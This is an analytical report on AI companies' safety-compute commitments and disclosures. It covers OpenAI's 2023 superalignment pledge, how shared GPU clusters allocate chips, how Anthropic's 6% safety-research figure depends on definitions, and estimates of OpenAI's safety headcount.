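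OpenAI's leaders have continued to speak about safety compute in general terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said of Astra, the company's new model, that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He did not say what share, and he did not mention the 2023 promise. He also said that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, the company's entire capacity at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s. A single training run therefore now uses roughly as many chips as OpenAI had when it made the promise, and the newer chips are generally faster.

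### Which statements can be true together?

The table below tests the main statements against five meanings the promise could have. The first four columns refer to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

- **Team, yearly:** the Superalignment team gets that amount of capacity in each of the four years.
- **Problem, yearly:** the same amount goes to superintelligence alignment each year, on any team.
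- **Problem, by 2027:** the compute goes to superintelligence alignment at any time before July 2027.
- **All safety, by 2027:** the compute goes to any safety work before July 2027, as Kwon implied.
- **All compute:** a fifth of OpenAI's current compute goes to safety work of any kind, as in a literal reading of Altman's post.

Each entry shows whether the statement could be true if the promise had that meaning, assuming the insiders were right about the team's compute. "Records" means that OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter now, and "2027" means that nobody can judge it before the four years end.

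| Statement | Team, yearly | Problem, yearly | Problem, by 2027 | All safety, by 2027 | All compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike: the team sometimes struggled for compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insiders: the team got far less than 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X users: the team never got the compute promised to it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Murati, as reported: the commitment was never realistic | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
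| Kwon: it covers safety work across the company | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Kwon: OpenAI continues to uphold it | No | Records | 2027 | 2027 | Records |
| Altman: 20% of "the computing resources" goes to safety | No | No | No | If he meant 2023 compute | Yes |
| Stein-Perlman: OpenAI may owe nothing until 2027 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Leike and the insiders were describing the team's compute, so they can be telling the truth whatever OpenAI's promise meant. But their accounts can prove that OpenAI broke the promise only if the promised compute was for the team.

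Kwon's claim that OpenAI is upholding the promise is false if the team was supposed to get a fifth of the 2023 compute every year. If the compute was for the problem rather than the team, and OpenAI could provide it at any time before July 2027, he and the insiders can both be right about the amounts.

The two accounts contradict each other on what the compute was for, and choosing a different date or denominator doesn't resolve this. Kwon's description is fully correct only if the promise covered every kind of safety work, and according to OpenAI's own announcement, it didn't.

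The announcement best supports the middle column, in which the compute is for superintelligence alignment and OpenAI has until July 2027. On that reading, OpenAI has not yet missed a deadline, and the phrase "never delivered" in the headline of Kahn's May 2024 report was premature. But the evidence suggests that OpenAI was not working towards keeping the promise. It turned down requests from the team it had called its chief bet, closed that team after ten months, and then described the promise in terms much easier to meet. OpenAI's records could change this conclusion if they show that other teams took over the research and received the compute.

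### Could OpenAI still keep it?

OpenAI could still keep the promise with a fairly small share of its computing capacity. If it owes a fifth of its 2023 capacity for one year in total and has provided nothing so far, it would have to run about 35,000 H100-equivalents continuously from early December 2026 to early July 2027, based on Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2023. That is around 2% of the capacity it had at the end of 2025. If it owes a fifth of the 2023 capacity for all four years and can provide it all at the end, it would need about 141,000 over the same months, or 8%. Including chips that were on order in July 2023 would raise both numbers, and subtracting whatever OpenAI has already provided would lower them.

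OpenAI would need both the chips and alignment experiments worth running on that scale. The Superalignment team's job in the early years was to develop those experiments, but its members said it was short of compute at the time.

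## Does a team have compute if it has a place in the queue but no fixed share?

The insiders complained about both the Superalignment team's regular budget and its refused requests for more. How much compute a team "has" depends on what it can count on. A quota is a fixed amount of compute that a company reserves for a team. Priority access is a place in the queue for shared compute, and it can give a team a great deal of compute or none, depending on who else is waiting.

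### How a shared cluster hands out chips

AI companies connect their machines into clusters that many teams share. Researchers submit jobs, and a program called a scheduler starts each job when enough machines are free. One of the best-documented schedulers is Google's Borg, which the company's engineers described in a 2015 paper.

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (acolyer, 2015) explains that Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds its owner's quota and queues the rest by priority. Google's teams pay more for high-priority quota than for low-priority quota.

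*Google Borg* (yangwwei, 2017) reports that Google limits the quota for important "production" jobs to the machines it actually has, so a team with enough of this quota can normally expect its job to run. At the lowest priority, everyone has infinite quota. Borg will accept a job of any size, but the job may wait in the queue because no machines are free. A team with only this kind of access may therefore get no compute, even though its quota is unlimited.

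Google also sells more low-priority quota than its machines could supply, because many teams buy more quota than they need as insurance against later shortages. Suppose four teams each hold a low-priority quota equal to 40% of a cluster. Together they hold 160%, which causes no trouble as long as they rarely need it at the same time. If production jobs take up 70% of the cluster and all four teams want the rest, each gets 7.5% on average. Adding up the quotas would greatly overestimate how much compute the teams could use.

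A team at the bottom of the queue can still get useful compute. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* reports, in figures reproduced by dirtysalt, that production jobs held about 70% of a cluster's processor capacity but accounted for only about 60% of the processing. Lower-priority jobs did the other 40%. But those were ordinary processors, often running services that are busier at some hours than others. A training run that keeps its AI chips busy day and night leaves much less capacity for lower-priority jobs.

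### How OpenAI shared its clusters

OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes how the company divided its research machines among teams. As the clusters grew, researchers had trouble getting all the capacity OpenAI had allocated to them. Its engineers built a program that reserved each team's allotted number of machines in each cluster for that team's jobs. Low-priority jobs could run on any team's machines, which let teams borrow from each other without negotiating.

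Part of the difficulty is that a large AI experiment spreads over many machines and often can't start until it has all of them. If two experiments each needed a whole cluster, the standard software might assign half the machines to each, and neither could run even though every machine was taken. OpenAI adopted an add-on that starts all the parts of a job together.

Interruptions waste compute for the same reason. When any part of one of OpenAI's largest jobs failed, the whole job stopped and had to restart from its last saved point. If a job on 640 chips saves its progress every two hours, an interruption wastes an hour on average, or 640 GPU-hours. The company's records would normally count those hours as compute the team used.

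OpenAI ran placeholder jobs on idle machines to stop another program from shutting the machines down. The scheduler removed the placeholders whenever real work arrived. A count of machines with a job on them would therefore have included idle ones, unless it left out the placeholders.

This account dates from January 2021, two and a half years before the Superalignment promise, and OpenAI may have changed its system since. But it shows that even a team with reserved machines can struggle to use its full allocation.

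### One week in a shared cluster

A hypothetical company has 16,000 identical research chips in two data centres. Its alignment team has a quota of 800 chips, or 5%, all in one data centre. The team wants to run three experiments for a full week. Two need 880 chips each and the third needs 640, so the team asks for 2,400 chips in total, including its quota. The company grants it 160 chips beyond the quota, all in the other data centre.

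The team has 960 chips split between two data centres, but it can't run an experiment that needs 880 because no experiment can run across both. It runs the 640-chip experiment and has no smaller jobs ready for the other 320 chips.

| Stage | Chips | GPU-hours in the week | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 800 | 134,400 | 5% |
| Requested | 2,400 | 403,200 | 15% |
| Granted | 960 | 161,280 | 6% |
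| Used | 640 | 107,520 | 4% |

The company can truthfully say, "We gave the alignment team more than its full quota, and it left a third of the chips idle." The team can truthfully say, "We got 40% of the compute we asked for, and two of our three experiments never ran." Both accounts omit that the extra chips were not next to the team's other chips. If they had been, the team could have run one of its larger experiments and used 5.5% of the company's chips instead of 4%.

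In 2021, it made little difference which machines a job used within one of OpenAI's clusters, but the clusters couldn't communicate with each other. A team with 500 chips in each of two clusters could not have run a 1,000-chip experiment. Splitting chips this way doesn't affect small experiments, so it hurts some kinds of safety research much more than others.

The quality of the chips can also affect the team's share of computing power. If the team's 960 chips were an older type with a third of the speed of the company's other chips, the 640 it used would be 4% of the chips but only about 1.4% of the computing power. The New Yorker's source on OpenAI's alignment team complained about this kind of gap. Older chips also tend to have less memory, so a large model may need more of them to run.

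The company could lend the team's 320 idle chips to a product team for the week. That would make good use of expensive hardware, and the alignment team would lose nothing if it had no jobs to run on them. But a report based on allocations would still list alignment's share as 6%, including the chips the product team was using.

### Is a fixed share better?

A team without a quota can end up with as much compute as a team with one. If the team without a quota gets 10% of the cluster for six weeks and nothing for the next six, it receives as many GPU-hours over the twelve weeks as a team with a fixed 5% quota.

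A queue might suit some researchers better than a fixed share, because they may spend weeks planning an experiment that then needs a lot of chips at once. A team that gets 10% of the chips for six weeks can run experiments twice as large as a team limited to 5%, and a shared pool leaves fewer chips idle while people are planning. So a company that chooses priority access over quotas isn't necessarily trying to deprive any team of compute.

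The team can't plan around chips it may not get. When a company is racing to finish a new model, the training run will probably take priority over a safety experiment that could wait, and another model often follows. The team's average compute use would then depend on how often the company was not in a hurry. Someone would also have to check that average at the end of the year, because "the team has access to our full cluster" would be true even if the team used none of it.

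A safety team with no fixed share could still be better off than one with a small quota if its jobs always ran first, since it would rarely have to wait and could use far more than that quota when it needed to. So a company that says its safety team has "priority access" should also say which other jobs can run before the team's or interrupt them.

### OpenAI's quarterly budget and flex requests

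OpenAI's system in 2023 and 2024 seems to have combined the two kinds of access. Each team had a quarterly budget, and researchers could ask for extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn reports that this extra capacity was called "flex" compute.

It isn't clear whether the quarterly amounts were quotas, with machines set aside for each team as in 2021, or targets that an urgent training run could override. Either way, a quarterly budget is a weak guarantee for a four-year research programme, because OpenAI would have to allocate the compute in 16 successive budgets. The team lasted ten months, so it probably went through three or four of them.

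The refused requests weaken one possible defence of OpenAI. A company could promise a team 20%, give it a quota of 2%, and supply the rest on request, in which case the small quota would reveal very little about the total. But if Kahn's sources are right, the Superalignment team got flex compute too rarely to make up the difference.

On their own, the refusals would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI has had a shortage of compute "for many years", as Brockman told taekim. If its leaders refused 80% of all flex requests, refusing 80% of the Superalignment team's would not have been unusual. Kahn's sources gave no refusal rate for this team or any other. Still, OpenAI had publicly promised compute to the Superalignment team and not to the others, and granting its flex requests was an obvious way to start keeping that promise.

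The team may also have borrowed idle chips, as OpenAI's system allowed in 2021, and so could have used more than its budget. The New Yorker's sources said the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. That figure could refer to its budget or to what its jobs used.

### How the companies divide compute now

More recent accounts suggest that research teams' access to compute has become less secure. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects every one to two months and use compute allocations to communicate their priorities to a research staff of about 500. This ranking may have replaced the quarterly budget Kahn described, or may only adjust it. Chen also said that people get creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for GPUs,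 so official allocations may not show exactly who ends up with them.

OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said executives often turned down researchers who didn't work on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT), or gave them too little to test their ideas. Chen rejected the report's claim that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. He said "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment.

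Chen and the researchers could both be right. If 60 of every 100 chips go to long-term research, 57 of those might go to research on language models and only three to other topics. Long-term research would have the majority Chen describes, but researchers who don't work on language models would still struggle to get a chip.

Leaders can also refuse a request for compute because they disagree about the science. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. He wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data, but Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing approach was more promising. OpenAI's leaders may have had similar doubts about some of the Superalignment team's experiments, although they had publicly called the team their chief research bet.

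The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes an internal market at Google Brain, one of the two labs that became Google DeepMind in 2023. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. The credits therefore didn't guarantee a fixed amount of compute, since a researcher could buy only half as much if the price doubled. Some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

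Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that one training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, which led some people to abandon their work. A team that held 5% of the chips but lost them for three months would have averaged 3.75% over the year.

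Google's customers compete with its own teams for chips. Google has deals to supply its AI chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic and Meta, and The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* points out that Google's own model teams can't use that capacity without queueing. A team can also lose compute because of poor results. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), an anonymous engineer says that Google generally responds to a seriously underperforming project with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

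Bargaining power can also affect how much compute a team gets. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, told The Star that Google offered her more compute to persuade her not to leave to start a company. This fits what Kahn's sources said about the Superalignment team after it lost Sutskever. Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities.

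Most of this reporting is about research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety teams. It doesn't show how many chips OpenAI's or Google's safety teams have now, what priority their jobs get, or whether executives refuse them more often than other teams. Outsiders don't even know exactly how OpenAI separates training compute from research compute in its accounts, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has published safety's share of its R&D compute for one week in July 2026, but a company-wide share doesn't show how much a particular team asked for or whether another team could take its chips.

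### Chips that have not arrived

All these arrangements divide chips a company already has. A promise based on secured compute also depends on when new hardware arrives and whether the supplier has to deliver it.

In November 2023, when OpenAI's board had fired Altman and Microsoft was offering to hire him and his staff, SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* examined what Microsoft owed OpenAI. Most of Microsoft's investment was computing credits, and the two companies had agreed on the sizes of the supercomputers Microsoft had to deliver. SemiAnalysis believed that Microsoft was on course to deliver much more than the contracts required and could withhold the extra. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so the question of withholding it never arose. But a count of OpenAI's secured compute that year would have been much larger if it included everything the company expected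 to receive, rather than only what Microsoft had to provide.

The gap between contracted capacity and working chips has since become very large. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to building 30 gigawatts of capacity. If a team had been promised 5% of that, it would be due 1.5 gigawatts, nearly four-fifths of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had running at the end of the year. Until the new data centres opened, OpenAI could deliver that share only by shutting down most of its other work.

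## What share goes to safety when a company publishes a figure?

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July had gone to safety research. Unlike OpenAI's July 2023 pledge, the estimate describes compute Anthropic had already used. But the 6% depends on what Anthropic chose to count, and other reasonable choices would have produced quite different percentages for the same week.

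### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic released the estimate a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things the company wants the public to be able to track: how compute is divided, how much AI research AI does itself, and how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own). Wheatley reports that Anthropic also described its methods so that other companies could make the same measurements.

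Anthropic considers the 6% conservative, according to 凤凰网, because it leaves out two kinds of work that many people would call safety: any work that makes models both safer and more capable, and running the classifiers that screen for misuse, which use other compute.

Both exclusions lower the number, possibly by a lot. If another 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to work with both effects, a company that counted such work as safety could have published 16% for the same week. Readers can treat 6% as a minimum for a broad definition of safety research, but they can't tell how much higher the broad figure would be, because news reports of the disclosure don't give the size of this mixed category.

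Classifiers could also use substantial compute. Anthropic runs a system that checks its own AI agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, 凤凰网 reports. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer. If Anthropic treats these systems as classifiers, the 6% excludes their compute even though they are safety measures.

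On the other hand, the 6% could overstate safety's share of computing power if safety research ran on slower chips and Anthropic counted chip-hours without adjusting for speed.

For now the public has to rely on Anthropic's own classification of its work. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like this one, with roughly the same access as its internal risk assessment teams.

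### The other figure, 12%

Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, about 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. 凤凰网 reports that safety research took 12% of the compute in AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D took 12% of all R&D compute, in which case the figure measures automation rather than safety's share.

If the Chinese report is right, AI-driven work used at most half of Anthropic's R&D compute, since safety's 12% of that half would already make up its full 6% of the total. If AI-driven work used a quarter, safety would have taken 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest, which would mean safety researchers rely on AI agents more heavily than their colleagues do.

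There is some reason to prefer the other version. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know the agents' current share. Anthropic estimates that Claude, its AI model, led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August, but this doesn't settle which version is correct, because the estimate comes from a sample of about 15,000 tasks and measures work rather than chip-hours. Agents could lead 26% of the work while using 12% of the compute. In either version, 12% is not the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety.

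### What one week can show

A week in July is good evidence about that week and much weaker evidence about the year, because large training runs come and go.

Suppose a company trains a large model for four weeks out of every twelve. Safety research gets 2% of R&D compute in those weeks and 8% in the other eight, so it averages 6%. A report on any single week would give 2% or 8%, and neither is close to the average. To interpret Anthropic's 6%, a reader needs to know whether the company was running a large training job at the time, and whether safety research was unusually busy or quiet.

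One week also can't show a trend, and at an AI company the safety share can change quickly. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. A safety share of 6% in July 2026 would be consistent with two different histories. If the company's R&D compute grew at that rate while safety research used a constant number of chips, the share would have been 12% in January and, if the pattern continued, would fall to 3% by the following January. If safety research grew as fast as the rest, the share would have stayed at 6% while the number of its chips doubled twice in a year.

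A company can pick a flattering week to report after the fact, or announce the dates in advance and schedule safety jobs for them. There is no evidence that Anthropic did either. Regular reports would make both harder, and Dean and Larsen suggest one every two weeks, covering the whole period since the last. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for having outside auditors verify such reports.

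### How much of all Anthropic's compute is that?

The 6% leaves out the compute used to serve customers, so safety research's share of everything Anthropic runs must be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 60% of Anthropic's spending on cloud compute in 2025 went to developing models, which would put safety research at roughly 3.6% of the total (6% of 60%).

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a similar result. From its accounts, Gan calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38% of compute spending in 2026, which leaves at least 62 to 73% for everything else. If R&D took that share, safety research would have had between 3.7% and 4.4% of all compute. About 4% is a sensible guess, but R&D's share may be lower because "everything else" also includes Anthropic's internal use of its models and presumably people who use Claude for free. These estimates also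 apply shares of spending over many months to chips used in one week.

Leaving compute for customers out of the total is reasonable if the question is how a company divides its research, but the resulting share can stay the same when compute moves from research to customers. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. Suppose a company with 100 chips uses 68 for R&D, including 4 for safety research. If customer demand surges and the company takes half the chips from every research team, safety research falls from 4 chips to 2, but its share of R&D compute is still 5.9%.

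### One breakdown, many safety shares

A full breakdown of a company's compute would let readers calculate whichever share they wanted. Dean and Larsen's proposal for regular disclosures includes an example of such a breakdown, along with a second version for a company that has slowed its development by moving compute away from capabilities R&D. Both use illustrative numbers that don't come from any company.

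| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use later trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The fifth row covers conversations and other customer use that the company later feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen count this, along with capabilities R&D, as compute that goes towards making models more capable. The total is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one.

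Non-capabilities R&D is the category closest to safety research, and the two authors use the terms almost interchangeably. If we treat them as the same, the breakdown gives at least five safety shares for each version of the company.

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Safety research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | 11.8% |
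| Safety research | R&D compute | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% | 22.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | R&D and classifier compute | 11.1% | 53.7% |

The third row is the kind of share Anthropic published, and 5.9% is almost exactly Anthropic's number. The match isn't corroboration, because Dean and Larsen made up their example two months after the disclosure and may well have had it in mind.

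A press office could also, by mistake or to mislead, divide the 8% for safety research and classifiers by the 68% for R&D and get 11.8%. This calculation is wrong because the 68% doesn't include the classifiers counted in the 8%.

From the first version of the company to the second, compute for safety research rises from 4% to 11% of the total, not quite threefold. Its share of R&D rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 36.7%. More than half of the change in that share comes from cutting capabilities R&D, but most people who saw the two R&D figures would conclude that the company had expanded its safety research enormously.

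The company could raise the percentage without giving safety research any more compute. If it cut capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of its compute, kept safety research at 4% and used the rest to serve customers, safety's share of R&D would rise from 5.9% to 17.4%. The company would not be doing more safety research, though it might well be safer, since slower development gives researchers more time to find problems. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate to slow down, so any comparison of its 6% with a later figure needs to account for changes in the rest of its R&D.

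### Where safety research ends

All these calculations assume that the company has already sorted its research into capabilities and everything else, and the sorting is the hardest part. One experiment can serve both safety and capabilities, and its main use can change after it ends. A safety team might develop a way to catch a model's false statements, and a product team might adopt it a few months later because customers like accurate answers. The company would then have to decide whether to revise its old figures.

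Dean and Larsen count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities. They include generating or filtering training data, so a job that removed both bomb-making instructions and badly written text from a dataset would count as capabilities. They also include AI agents that write code for such projects.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, they use a looser test, under which research counts as non-capabilities if its effect on capabilities is "minimal". A project that mainly improves safety but helps capabilities a little passes this test but fails the strict one. Much safety research probably fits that description. Dean and Larsen don't mind exactly where the boundary falls, as long as nobody can count work that greatly advances AI as non-capabilities.

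Their priority makes sense for a system meant to slow AI down, which is also what Westover and Sheffield want. They set three requirements for a definition of capabilities activities. Restricting those activities should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still work if companies relabel their projects to get around it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

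The simplest definition that meets all three criteria would count everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield think a narrower one may be worth the added complexity, partly because it would let companies spend their remaining compute on safety. They would also exempt some customer access, which spreads power as well as information about what the models can do. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities.

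That rule works well for limiting capabilities research, but it poorly measures how much safety research a company does. A company could spend a fifth of its R&D compute on projects that make its models much safer and slightly more capable, and none of it would count as safety research. Westover and Sheffield are also prepared to drop the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it proves too hard to administer. No company's research would then count as safety research.

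The rule can also overstate safety's share, because research that doesn't improve capabilities isn't necessarily about safety. Westover and Sheffield would also exempt "narrow product development", which might include tuning a model for one customer's software. If a quarter of the 4% in Dean and Larsen's example were such work, only 3% of the company's compute would go to safety research, or 4.4% of its R&D compute.

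Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, since such activities can't do much to speed up AI. But some safety research needs little compute, so it would be unwise to ignore these activities when judging a company's safety work.

### A small category is easy to get wrong

In the example without a slowdown, capabilities R&D uses 16 times as much compute as safety research, so a mistake that barely changes the capabilities figure can change the safety figure a lot. Suppose two reviewers disagree about how to classify projects that use 2% of the company's compute. The first counts them as capabilities R&D, which puts capabilities at 64% of all compute and safety at 4%. The second counts them as safety research, which puts capabilities at 62% and safety at 6%. The difference would hardly matter to a regulator trying to limit capabilities R&D, but it raises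 safety's share of R&D from 5.9% to 8.8%.

Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company were trying hard to mislead. If they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the whole safety category in their example. Such auditing could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research but far too inaccurate to show whether safety research had doubled.

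The mistakes would probably inflate the safety share. Under a limit on capabilities R&D, each project that a company labels as safety leaves more room for the rest, and a company that wants to look responsible has the same incentive even without a limit. Dean and Larsen include misclassified projects among the abuses that worry them most, and point out that misclassification can happen without deliberate deception. A researcher who knows that safety projects get approved faster may describe an ambiguous project as safety work and believe the description.

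Anthropic went against that incentive by excluding work that affects both safety and capabilities, which makes its 6% more credible than a higher number with a vaguer definition. But someone had to judge which projects had no meaningful effect on capabilities, and a stricter or more lenient judge might have arrived at 4% or 9%. A company could avoid much of this problem by publishing the mixed category separately, so that readers could count it as safety, as capabilities or as some of each.

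### Is 6% a small share?

The 6% figure seems to have drawn little published criticism, so Anthropic has not had to defend it beyond the caveats it published with it. The obvious complaint is that 6% is low for a company that presents itself as unusually concerned about AI's dangers.

Anthropic's figure is far below what some researchers have asked for, though the two aren't directly comparable. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that safety and ethical use should get a third or more of the budget for AI R&D. That budget includes salaries as well as chips, and "safety and ethical use" is broader than Anthropic's definition. A company could spend a third of its R&D money on safety but only a tenth of its R&D compute if it had large safety teams that ran small experiments.

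Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model. This partly answers the complaint, because it explains why a serious safety programme could have a small share. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's programme has all the compute it could use well, since a team whose requests are refused can end up with the same percentage as a team that asks for little. To tell which is the case, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic's safety researchers requested and how often managers refused.

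A small share of a very large total can also be a lot of compute. If Anthropic had spent 6% of its R&D compute on safety throughout 2025, that would have been worth about $250 million, based on Epoch AI's figure of $4.1 billion for the total. Its spending has grown a great deal since. Most universities and non-profit groups could not afford even a small fraction of $250 million. A 6% share therefore looks generous compared with other investments in alignment, which is the standard Jan Leike applied to the July 2023 pledge, but small compared with the rest of Anthropic's R&D.

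It is also unclear how much more safety a larger share would buy. In the economic model Gan uses to study who should pay for safety compute, half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns it by studying models already in use, for instance. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% of all compute then speeds up learning by only about a fifth:

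*½ × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.21*

These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the second may be badly wrong for research that only works at large scale. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips, a team with 500 learns nothing from it until it gets the other 500, whereas the second assumption implies that the team would learn 71% as much (the square root of a half). Leike's plan for Superalignment relied on research of this kind in its later years.

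### What other companies have published

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure that gives safety's share of a defined total over a stated period. When Gan needed a realistic division of compute for the model in November 2026, the only company figures in the model's table of sources were Anthropic's. The model's own split is an assumption: 50% of compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

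OpenAI has come closest with its 20% commitment, but in his 2024 letter to US senators, Jason Kwon gave no amounts and did not say what the company had delivered so far. OpenAI's newer figure is more specific: its safety monitors use about 20% as much compute as the models they monitor. This figure covers compute for supervising models in use, which Anthropic left out of its 6%.

In the version of Dean and Larsen's example without a slowdown, customers use 21% of the company's compute, including the part the company later trains on. If the company monitored all of that at OpenAI's ratio, monitoring would use another 4.2% of its compute, slightly more than its safety research does. OpenAI could therefore use a lot of compute for monitoring and very little for safety research, or a lot for both, and its 20% figure would be the same.

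Even if all five companies published a percentage, ranking them would be a mistake unless they used the same rules to calculate it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between companies still need a common method and independent verification.

The choice of rules could easily affect the published share more than any real difference between companies. Suppose that 12 of the 64 percentage points for capabilities R&D in Dean and Larsen's example went to work that also made models safer. The company would report that 5.9% of its R&D compute went to safety if it followed Anthropic's rules. Sam Altman's 2024 description of OpenAI's commitment covered safety efforts across the whole company, so under that description the same company could also count the classifiers and the 12 points of mixed work, and announce that 20% of all its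 compute went to safety.

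## How many people work on safety, and what happens to the count when teams are reorganised?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave one of the few available estimates of the size of its safety staff. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. AGI safety is research on keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

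An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. The spokesperson neither disputed the estimate nor offered another one. OpenAI had the staff list and could easily have corrected a large error, so its failure to do so is weak evidence for Kokotajlo's estimate. But companies often refuse to discuss staff numbers, whether or not a critic has them right.

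### Whom did Kokotajlo count?

Goldman does not explain how Kokotajlo arrived at his numbers. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier but still had friends working on AGI safety there, so he probably relied on memory, what they told him and public announcements.

Those announcements support Kokotajlo's estimate of the drop. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Jan Leike and the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, from May 2024, adds five more, including Kokotajlo. That makes 15 names, about as many as the 14 departures his estimate implies. His description of people "individually giving up" doesn't fit all 15, because OpenAI dismissed two of them over alleged leaks.

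The starting figure of 30 is harder to confirm. About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it in May 2024, and all seven on The Decoder's list had already left by then. That makes about 32 before counting anyone on AGI Readiness, a separate team that studied how to prepare the company and the world for AGI. Some of the 25 may have joined to replace people who had left. If not, Kokotajlo must have left out some members of these teams, perhaps because he didn't consider their work AGI safety.

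He also left out most of the people who made OpenAI's existing products safer. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), the company replaced its trust and safety division with three teams after the division's head stepped down: Superalignment; Preparedness, which assessed the risks of new models; and Safety Systems, which worked on deploying models safely. Leike estimated in 2023 that probably more than a hundred people worked on aligning current products. Adding 100 of them to Kokotajlo's 30 would make the same 14 departures a loss of 11% instead of 47%.

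Which count is better depends partly on how soon AGI might arrive. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought AGI was decades away and that fears about it were overblown. They would presumably care more about the hundred people than the 30. But the two kinds of work overlap, since some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots came from AGI safety researchers.

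### What 14 departures do to the total

Kokotajlo's figure of 16 counts the people who remained from an original group of 30. It doesn't include new staff, so it can't show how many people were working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024.

There is no public figure for how many AGI safety researchers OpenAI hired that year. If it hired 12, it would have had 28, almost as many as before. The company's total headcount more than doubled, from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. The table uses Kokotajlo's estimate, those totals and the hypothetical 12 hires.

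| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original AGI safety staff who left | 14 ÷ 30 | 47% |
| AGI safety staff after 12 hires, compared with the original number | 28 ÷ 30 | 93% |
| Share of the company at the start | 30 ÷ 770 | 3.9% |
| Share of the company after 12 hires | 28 ÷ 1,700 | 1.6% |
| Share of the company with no hires | 16 ÷ 1,700 | 0.9% |

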